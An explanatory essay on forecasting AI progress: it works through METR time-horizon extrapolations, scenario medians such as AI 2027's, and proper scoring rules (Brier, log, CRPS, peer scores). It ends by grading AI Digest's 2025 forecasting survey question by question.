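Because the horizon grows by multiplication, they average doublings rather than hours. The three rates give 4.1, 2.8 and 1.9 doublings in a year. Her weighted average is 3.48 doublings, which gives a median of 60 hours, and his is 2.46, which gives a median of 29.

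They can measure their uncertainty in doublings too. Her three rates have a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, and his have one of 0.7. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies another 0.5 if it is a 95% interval. Both add 0.8 for surprises, such as a new kind of model or a revised test. That last number is a judgment, but revisions can be large. The new task set alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

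The squares of independent uncertainties add, so her total is √(0.8² + 0.5² + 0.8²), or 1.24 doublings. His is slightly smaller, but he rounds it up to the same figure. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which here means dividing and multiplying the median by three. People usually make their intervals too narrow when forecasting fast-growing quantities. In the 2025 survey, only 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the actual figure.

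To find the probability that the horizon exceeds 24 hours, they calculate how many standard deviations 24 hours lies below the median. Her median of 60 hours is log₂(60/24) = 1.32 doublings above 24 hours, or 1.07 standard deviations, so a normal distribution gives an 86% chance of a horizon longer than 24 hours.

| | Fast forecaster | Gradual forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60 hours | 29 hours |
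| 80% interval | 20 to 180 hours | 10 to 88 hours |
| Chance of more than 24 hours | 86% | 59% |
| The same chance if the baseline is 20% lower | 79% | 49% |

The last row allows for a correction that neither forecaster could have known about in January. METR (2026) explained in March that a term in its curve-fitting had made the curves too shallow, and that removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. With the full 20% reduction, Opus 4.5 starts at 256 minutes and the three projections fall to about 73, 29 and 16 hours.

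The correction also slows the trend a little, because it lowered the figures for recent models more than those for early ones. If the end of a two-year trend falls by 20% and its start does not change, a doubling time of 89 days becomes about 93, and the fastest projection falls further, to 66 hours. These changes are well within both forecasters' intervals, but they lower the gradual forecaster's probability of a "yes" from above 50% to about 50%.

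METR's March analysis found other reasonable choices that would lower the estimates further. For example, correcting for random errors in the estimated task lengths might cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. Someone predicting METR's published number should weight these choices by how likely METR is to adopt them, but a forecaster interested in what AI can really do should take them all into account.

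### Checking the answer against the scale

METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, but the fast forecaster gave a 94% chance to a value above that, and the gradual forecaster gave 76%. METR's task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The fast forecaster's median was twice the length of the longest task.

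Both forecasters should have stated a separate probability that METR would publish no reliable figure. They could also have switched to the 80% horizon, which was still only about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to the METR chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A threshold of 42 hours would have separated the forecasters slightly better than 24 hours, at 66% against 34%, but it is even further beyond what METR could measure.

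The scale also changed during the year. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Anyone who extrapolated from the January table was therefore predicting a result on a different set of tasks, which is one reason to include a generous allowance for surprises.

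Even a reliable time horizon on METR's tasks would be a poor baseline for a question about ordinary work. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

### A scenario's date and its author's median

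Some forecasters start from a story rather than a trend, and readers can easily mistake the date in the story for the date its author expects. Suppose an author gives full automation of coding an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later decades. The author might sensibly set a scenario in 2027, the most likely single year, but their median is the end of 2029. An analyst who mistook 2027 for the median would put the chance of arrival by the end of that year at 50%, when the author's forecast implies only 26%.

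*AI 2027* is a similar case. It has coding fully automated in early 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives later medians for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo's is 2029 and Lifland's is in the early 2030s.

A scenario can be adjusted as evidence comes in. AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted. In the original scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it begins after 32 months, in December 2027, and ends in mid-2029. The group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The result is still a rescaled scenario, and its takeoff starts earlier than either author's median.

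Turning a scenario into a benchmark figure is harder still. One of the group's models implies that a world on AI 2027's schedule would reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Its newer model implies a horizon of about a year for the same schedule. The group also found an error in one of its original graphs. Measured progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the central AI 2027 trajectory but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph. A question writer who took a number from that graph would have attributed to AI 2027 a prediction that its model didn't make.

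### Getting numbers from an outlook that gives none

The gradual forecaster's weights are invented. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on how fast AI methods improve, they might accept the fast forecaster's weights for METR's tasks. In that case, the difference between 86% and 59% doesn't result from their outlook.

It is best to ask people for their own numbers, and a few simple questions are enough. The organizer first asks for the median, the value that the person thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below. The organizer then asks for a high value that the person sees a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, and a low value that the person sees a one-in-ten chance of falling below. The organizer then reads back a consequence, such as "Your numbers give a 59% chance of more than 24 hours," because people often revise their numbers when they hear what those numbers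 imply.

If the authors decline, the organizer can recruit other people who accept the written argument and publish the numbers under those people's names. If nobody will answer, the analyst can offer a range, quote the passages it is based on, and send it to the authors for correction before the closing date.

The analyst should then test whether the conclusion holds across the whole range. Suppose the gradual outlook could imply anything from 50% to 80% on the 24-hour question, while the fast forecaster says 86%. A "yes" would favor the fast outlook by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and a "no" would favor the gradual outlook by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6. Each answer favors the same outlook across the whole range, but a "yes" might be very weak evidence.

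An organizer has to ask forecasters for probabilities before the result is known, as METR's November update shows. METR had AI models design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He had good reason, since his own group had watched agents fail at open-ended research in July. But he doesn't appear to have given a probability for METR's result, so there is no forecast to score. Before the test, an organizer could have asked both sides for the probability that METR's staff would find at least one of the designs useful.

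### How far to move when news arrives

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after AI Digest's survey for 2025 opened. The final FrontierMath score was 40.7%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so the two medians were near 11% and 51%. Later respondents overreacted slightly to the announcement, but their forecasts were closer to the final score.

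It isn't obvious how much forecasters should have raised their forecasts after o3's result. Suppose someone had forecast 11% when the best score was 2%, then learned that o3 had scored 24%. Adding the same nine points to the new score gives 33%. But in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a nine-point rise is a larger change near 0% or 100% than near 50%, and the change that takes 2% to 11% takes 24% to 66%. The outcome was between 33% and 66%. Both calculations assume that a full year's progress was still to come, but o3's score may already have included some of that progress.

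Epoch AI's reviewer made a related mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Even 75% seemed reasonable to the reviewer, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The reviewer later concluded that those levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, and admitted they had given too much weight to o3.

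The two imagined forecasters faced a similar test within weeks. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours. The three trends would have put a model released then at roughly 5.5 to 9.5 hours, depending on the size of the baseline correction, so the result looked like a sharp acceleration. Without the publicly available tasks, however, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, within that range. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well. The forecasters had reason to raise their medians, but not to assume that growth had permanently sped up.

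A forecaster can also count the same news twice. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A trend fitted to models from 2026 already includes some of that speed-up, so a forecaster who also halved the trend's doubling time would count that part twice. Halving a 131-day doubling time raises the growth expected in a year from sevenfold to 48-fold.

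The January forecasters didn't know METR's estimate, so it would be unfair to compare them with someone who did. Forecasts need dates and should be compared only with others made on the same information. For the 2025 survey, that means separating the answers given before o3 from those given after it. On a platform that allows revisions, the organizer can pick a few dates in advance and compare the forecasts that stood on each.

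### Errors in forecasters' written reasons

A few dozen respondents to the 2025 survey explained their forecasts. They may not be typical, but their explanations show where the forecasts went wrong.

Epoch AI suspects that respondents who forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82 never considered that limit. A few may instead have been relying on the ceiling of around 2.0 with no time limit, which Binksmith and colleagues had also given them.

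Several forecasts started from old figures. The organizers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity competition tasks, was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62% and the final score was 82%. Adding the expected 27-point gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on a top score of 55%, although the best score had risen to 62% during December 2024. Others could see o3's reported 71.7%, which the organizers later said didn't count because it was the best of five attempts. The outdated figure mattered less here because the median forecast was too high anyway. Some respondents forecast close to 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is past its early stage.

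The question about public concern asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round 1% or 2% because they expected concern to grow but stay small. The baseline was about 0.4% and the answer was about 0.6%, whereas 2% would have been a fivefold rise. Forecasters who had written down the growth factor would probably have noticed how large a rise they were predicting.

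Another error came from a question with two ways to resolve "yes". OpenAI would rate a model as high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it helped an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first route was hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the second, and the question resolved "yes". A forecaster should estimate each route separately before combining them.

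Finally, many respondents lowered their forecasts because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. As with public releases, forecasters should estimate ability and publication separately, but here they also need to include everyone who might publish. The o1 score that the organizers missed, for example, came from an outside evaluator. If a model has a 90% chance of passing some threshold and its developer has a 50% chance of reporting the score, the chance of a published pass is 45%. An outside evaluator with an independent 60% chance of publishing the score raises that to 72%.

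## Scoring the forecasts when the year is over

Once the questions have resolved, the organizer has to compare the probabilities people stated with what happened. An obvious method, awarding each forecaster the probability they gave to the correct answer, rewards exaggeration. Under this method, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the answer is "yes". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. A forecaster who thinks a six has a one-in-six chance can expect an average score of 0.72 for saying so, but 0.80 for saying 5%.

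Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and the log score.

### The Brier score and the log score

For n yes-or-no questions, let p be the stated probability of "yes" and let y be 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Then:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Log score = Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

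A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time always gets 0.25. For the log score, higher is better, and the maximum is zero, which a forecaster reaches only by being completely certain and right on every question.

A short calculation proves that the Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is q but states p. The expected score on that question is

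q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². They can't control the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 86% but says 95% therefore adds 0.09², or 0.0081, to their expected score. With the log score, misstating a belief adds an expected loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the statement, which is also zero only when they match.

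The two rules can still disagree about who did better. Suppose three questions resolve "yes", "yes" and "no".

| Forecaster | Stated chances of "yes" | Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.327 | −4.63 |
| B | 40%, 40%, 60% | 0.360 | −2.75 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.250 | −2.08 |

A was nearly perfect twice and badly wrong once. B was slightly on the wrong side of 50% every time. A has the better Brier score because one bad miss can add at most 1 to the sum of squares. A has the worse log score because giving 1% to something that happened adds a penalty of 4.61 by itself. Forecasting 50% on every question would have beaten both A and B on either score.

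Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so adding more questions may not remove the disagreement. An organizer who picks the rule after seeing the answers may therefore be deciding which forecaster wins.

The log score suits questions about unlikely but serious events. Suppose one forecaster gives a major AI-run cyberattack a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores on that question are almost the same, at 0.980 and 1.000, while their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Metaculus says it prefers log scores partly because it is interested in unlikely but consequential events.

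The Brier score penalizes confident errors less than the log score does, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers it suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. It is a reasonable choice for a public survey in which many respondents have never used probabilities, since one careless 99% won't decide anyone's result. It also reduces the effect of a question that a judge resolves wrongly. With the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can never recover, so organizers usually restrict the range of probabilities. Metaculus, for example, accepts 0.1% to 99.9%.

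### Why log scores measure evidence

The log score also helps compare two outlooks, because the difference between their total scores is the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio. A gave the actual sequence of answers a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0098. B gave it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. The likelihood ratio is 6.53 to 1 in favor of B, so B's total log score is 1.88 higher than A's.

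This always holds, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

(A's total log score) − (B's total log score) = ln(A's probability for all the answers ÷ B's probability for all the answers).

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) credit the point to the statistician I. J. Good, who called this logarithm the weight of evidence. Someone who started at even odds between the two forecasters' accounts of the year would end at 6.5 to 1 in favor of B's. The difference between two Brier scores can't be converted to odds in this way.

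Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes account of the earlier answers. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of forecasts, each conditional on the outcomes before it. This matters for AI questions because one strong model can settle several at once.

For example, suppose there is one question about OpenAI's revenue and one about Anthropic's. The fast side gives each an 80% chance of "yes", and the gradual side gives each 40%. Both resolve "yes". Adding the log scores gives a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2, or 4 to 1 for the fast side. But suppose both sides expected the companies to rise and fall together. After a "yes" for OpenAI, the fast side would have given Anthropic 95% and the gradual side 80%. The correct ratio is then (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80), or about 2.4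 to 1. It is lower because the gradual side would have been much less surprised by the second "yes" after seeing the first.

An organizer can let people revise their forecasts as answers arrive, then score the last forecast made before each question resolves. This helps little with most one-year questions, because they resolve together at the end of December, after the closing date. For the few most closely related pairs of questions, it is better to have people forecast the second question at the start under each possible answer to the first, then score the forecast whose condition came true.

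Another convenient property of the log score, described in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), is that it comes out the same whether an organizer asks about two independent events separately or as a single event. The Brier score depends on which way the organizer asks. Suppose C gives two independent events 95% and 45%, D gives both 64%, and both happen. D has the better Brier score on the two separate questions. If the organizer had asked only whether both would happen, C would have said 43% and D 41%, and C would have had the better Brier score. C has the better log score either way.

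### Scoring a number instead of a yes or no

For numerical forecasts, the usual counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes every possible threshold, looks at the probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below it, calculates the squared error, and adds up the errors across all thresholds. If F(x) is the stated probability of a result no higher than x, and y is the actual result, then

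CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a company's revenue a 50% chance of being $20 billion and a 50% chance of being $40 billion, and it turns out to be $30 billion. For every threshold between $20 billion and $40 billion, the forecaster's probability is 0.5 away from the truth, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Over that $20 billion range, this adds up to a CRPS of $5 billion. The CRPS of a single number stated with certainty is the size of the miss, so a forecast of $24 billion scores $6 billion, slightly worse than the vague forecast.

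The score depends on the scale. Suppose METR had published a usable time horizon of 40 hours, and compare the two imagined forecasters, whose medians were 60 hours (fast) and 29 hours (gradual). Measured in hours, the fast forecaster's CRPS is about 17 and the gradual forecaster's is about 8, so the gradual forecaster clearly wins. Measured in doublings, the scores are 0.40 and 0.36, nearly a tie. The results differ because the fast forecaster gave a one-in-ten chance of more than 180 hours, and a miss of 140 hours on the high side counts far more in hours than in doublings. For quantities that grow by multiplication, organizers should normally use doublings or another logarithmic scale, and announce this before the closing date.

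Numerical forecasts can also be given a log score, which uses only the probability density the forecaster placed at the actual result. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two forecasters who assign the same probability to the number of goals actually scored in a soccer match. They get the same log score, even though one of them also thought wildly different numbers were likely. The CRPS gives them different scores. But the log score is more sensitive to overconfidence. When Metaculus analyzed 88 numerical AI questions, its two ways of combining users' forecasts had similar CRPS results, 0.096 and 0.103, but differed more on the log score. The second method pushed forecasts toward the extremes, which made existing overconfidence worse.

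Many surveys collect only a median and an 80% interval, which isn't enough to calculate the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score for such cases. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times any distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The combined revenue question in AI Digest's 2025 survey resolved at $30.4 billion. An interval of $12 billion to $26 billion would have scored 14 + 10 × 4.4, or 58. A much wider one, $10 billion to $45 billion, would have scored 35.

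### Coverage as a check on calibration

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the result. If someone's 80% intervals contain the result only half the time, they are too narrow. Coverage is easy to calculate and explain, but it can't replace a score, because a forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by giving four absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one.

Gneiting and Raftery show a subtler version of this problem in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest intervals, at an average width of 3.79, had a worse interval score than one with an average width of 4.00. Its average was lower because its intervals were very narrow exactly when the outcome was most uncertain.

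Coverage can also mislead when many people answer the same question. If a hundred people give intervals for one company's revenue, a single surprise can make most of the intervals miss, so the result is weak evidence of whether those people are usually overconfident. Testing for overconfidence takes many questions, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer of ten independent 80% intervals right.

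### Allowing for hard questions

An absolute score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. A forecaster who answers only easy questions can have a better average than a more skillful one who answers them all. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same questions.

Metaculus's peer score deals with this by comparing each forecaster with the others on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20, and their peer scores are +63, +20 and −84. Apart from rounding, peer scores on a question always add up to zero, and if the outcome surprises everyone equally, each forecaster gets zero.

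A weakness of peer scores is that they depend on who else took part. The same forecasts from someone with the gradual outlook could score high against careless enthusiasts and low against careful skeptics. With only two people or teams, this problem disappears, and the peer score is 100 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

Metaculus used this two-sided version in the second quarter of 2025 to compare a team of forecasting bots with a team of professionals. On 55 yes-or-no questions, the bots averaged −14.8, which means the professionals had typically given about 1.16 times as much probability to what happened. That small advantage per question adds up to about 8.1 nats over 55 questions, or odds of more than 3,000 to 1 if the questions were independent.

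Timing also affects the score on platforms where people can revise their forecasts. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole life. A question such as "Will any model pass this threshold by December?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. If scoring stopped at resolution, people could improve their scores by forecasting nearly 100% in January and lowering their forecasts later, since any early resolution would have to be a "yes". Metaculus prevents this by counting the days after an early resolution as zeros in the average.

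### Hits, partials and misses

Many published predictions don't include probabilities. The best-known regular example is the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field that closes with about ten predictions and grades them the following year. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The latest batch, from 2025, had two hits, five partials and three misses.

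It is hard to say whether 33 hits is a good record without knowing how likely the predictors thought each event was. If they gave each event an even chance, they should have expected about 34 hits, and 33 is close to that. If they gave each event an 80% chance, they should have expected 55 and were badly overconfident, while at 20% they should have expected 14 and got far more than that.

A hit rate also rewards people for choosing safe predictions. Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions that everyone agrees are 95% likely. Another picks ten events that most people give a 10% chance, and knows that each really has a 30% chance. The safe forecaster can expect 9.5 hits and the knowledgeable one only three. If both had stated probabilities and received a log score, the knowledgeable forecaster could have expected to beat everyone else by a total of 1.5 nats, and the safe one could have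 expected only to tie.

The *State of AI Report* acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual would score well without being informative, and most of its predictions are bolder than that. But some of its correct predictions were fairly safe. It predicted in 2023 that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, and in 2024 that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position.

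Some of the grades are also debatable. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with the reason for its grade. One 2021 prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. The graders called it a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. Under their definition, a threshold that someone approached but didn't cross counts as a partial. In the 2023 batch, a prediction explained as "Not yet, but there's still time" got a partial, while another explained as "Not quite yet — let's give it another year" got a miss.

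To their credit, the graders publish all of this, so anyone can check it. The easiest improvement would be to put a probability beside each prediction, along with a forecast from people who didn't write it. Clearer wording would also help, since one of the nine open predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027," which doesn't define AGI.

### The pace multiplier

A scenario such as AI 2027 gives a path rather than a set of probabilities, so readers can compare it with events by using a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. One way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the time the scenario took to reach today's actual level by the time that has passed.

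Suppose that in a scenario, a company's annualized revenue doubles every six months, rising from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year. The actual figure after a year is $20 billion. The scenario reached that level after six months, so the multiplier is 6/12, or 0.5. Comparing the gains in dollars would instead give 10/30, or 0.33, so the choice of scale affects the multiplier, as it does the CRPS.

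The method gives wrong answers after a measure reaches its maximum. Suppose a scenario has a benchmark score rising from 60% by five points a month, so that it reaches 100% after eight months, but the actual score rises twice as fast and reaches 100% after four. At that moment the multiplier is 8/4, or 2, which is correct. A grader who waits until December and compares the total gains will divide 40 points by 40 and conclude that progress is exactly on schedule. A grader who compares times will divide eight months by twelve and get 0.67, and that figure will keep falling while the score stays at 100%. Graders should therefore calculate the multiplier as of the date when the score crossed some level well below the maximum.

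A wrong starting estimate can distort the score just as much. Suppose a scenario estimated that AI made research 1.3 times as fast at the start of the year and predicted 1.6 times by the end. Better evidence then shows that the speedup actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Measured from the scenario's starting estimate, there was no progress, although the real gain of 0.2 was two thirds of the predicted 0.3.

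In the grading of AI 2027, for example, research speed-up received a figure of only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this figure refers to the pace of progress, not the size of the speed-up, and that it is low mainly because the graders had revised their view of the starting level. AI Futures Project thinks this revision arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

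Even a well-measured multiplier doesn't show how confident the scenario's authors were, because it would be the same whether they gave the scenario a 10% or a 90% chance.

### Bets as scores between two people

A bet at fixed odds is also a kind of score. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus, in *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay Marcus $5,000 if the AI market didn't crash by the end of 2026, and that Marcus would pay Remmelt $25,000 if it did. If Remmelt thinks a crash has probability p, he expects to gain

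25,000p − 5,000(1 − p) = 30,000p − 5,000 dollars,

which is positive when p is above one in six, or 16.7%. Marcus gains on average if p is lower.

They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's falling below $400 million in either year, or Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue falling below $8.5 billion. A collapse in share prices alone wouldn't count. As of 4 December 2026 the bet is formally still open, but OpenAI and Anthropic have earned far more than these amounts in both years, so Remmelt looks almost certain to lose.

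The bet shows only whether each person's probability of a crash was above or below 16.7%. Suppose Remmelt's probability was 30% and Marcus's was 5%. If no crash occurs, Marcus wins $5,000, but the likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1 in his favor. If a crash occurs, the ratio is 6 to 1 in Remmelt's favor.

The odds of a bet can be more informative than who wins it. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the skeptic Gary Marcus (not the Marcus of the other bet) and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten difficult tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth it, whereas Marcus could accept it even if he thought AI would probably succeed.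 In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

People who want a bet to reflect their exact probabilities can agree that whoever has the worse log score pays the other the difference. At $100 per nat, someone who said 80% would receive $69 from someone who said 40% if the answer was "yes", and pay them $110 if it was "no". By their own probabilities, the first person would expect to win about $33 and the second about $38. Both should write down their probabilities before seeing the other's, and they should agree on a minimum and maximum probability to limit the possible loss.

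### Rules to fix before the year starts

In the example with A and B, annulling the third question would raise A's total log score from −4.63 to −0.02 and B's from −2.75 to −1.83, so A would win clearly instead of losing clearly. Because a small administrative decision like this can reverse the result of a year's forecasting, the organizer should publish rules for such decisions before the closing date.

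The person who resolves the questions should not have forecast on them, and should have a named substitute. Ideally, the resolver doesn't see anyone's forecasts until every answer is final, and so can decide whether to annul a question using only its text and the evidence. An annulled question should be removed from everyone's score, including the scores of forecasters who had done well on it.

The weight given to each question also needs to be public, because it can change the result. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions that AI Futures Project graded were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean pace of 75%, but averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Metaculus gives lower weights to strongly related questions in its tournaments. With log scores, halving a question's weight replaces its likelihood ratio with the square root, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. This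 corrects only roughly for the overlap between questions, and conditional forecasts are better if people are willing to make them.

Skipped questions are easy to score wrongly. Metaculus gives them a peer score of zero, which means "as good as average". But zero is a perfect Brier or log score, so an organizer who left blanks as zero would reward people for not answering. The organizer can instead fill each gap with the median of the other forecasts, or compare two people only on questions both answered. The second method is better for comparing outlooks, as long as neither side can choose its questions after seeing how the year is going. In a tournament, adding up peer scores instead of averaging them gives people a reason to answer every question. In the 2025 bot tournament, some bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished much lower because they had answered too few questions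 to show that their averages weren't luck.

Finally, forecasters need a way to challenge resolutions. The organizer might post each resolution with its source and allow two weeks for written challenges. A panel of three could decide them. Each side would choose one member, and those two would choose the third. The panel should explain its decision by referring to the published wording, and that decision should be final. If the panel can't agree, the organizer can publish the scores under both answers to show whether the dispute affects the result.

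## What the graded forecasts for 2025 and 2026 found

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the best place to start grading, because hundreds of people answered the same questions and nearly all the outcomes are known. The 421 respondents were an unusual group, and most came through AI Digest's own channels. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

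These opinions are fairly common among people who work on AI safety, but we can't tell from the results how well economists or the general public would have done.

### The 2025 survey, question by question

Every question in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was optional, and the number of answers fell from 380 on RE-Bench to 317 on revenue and public concern.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
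|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes | |
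| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) rating rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | |
| Its persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Annulled | |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes | |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

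The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it combines forecasts from before the o3 announcement, which were far too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, but the best single model scored 80.9%. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at some point, so the forecast was close to their combined result.

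Cybench and OSWorld scores rose faster than the median respondent expected. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was listed as 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the median nearly 13 points too low, a bigger miss than on SWE-bench Verified. The five benchmark medians were about right on average, but two were well below the outcome.

Binksmith and colleagues also showed respondents human scores for comparison. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks, almost exactly the best AI score at the end of 2025, although most of the tasks had changed by then. On RE-Bench, the median human expert scored 0.66 with eight hours per task, and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The AI score of 1.13 is between these scores, but it covers only five of the seven problems.

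Forecasters did less well on the risk ratings. Their medians were 60%, 30% and 65% for three events that all happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. This result depends on the organizers' decision to resolve the CBRN question "yes". OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous, like the one on persuasion. According to Epoch AI, it eventually resolved "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original definition. Without that question, the Brier score would have improved to 0.141.

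The other two risk questions hardly tested forecasts for the whole year, because OpenAI's o3-mini and its research agent, Deep Research, had reached the medium ratings before the rating scheme changed in April, about three months after the survey closed.

The largest proportional errors were in the forecasts for revenue and public concern. The median forecast for revenue was too low, with actual revenue 1.9 times as high, and the median forecast for public concern was too high, at 3.2 times the outcome. A few respondents put public concern above 5% because they expected job losses and worries about safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suggests that people were less accurate about real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

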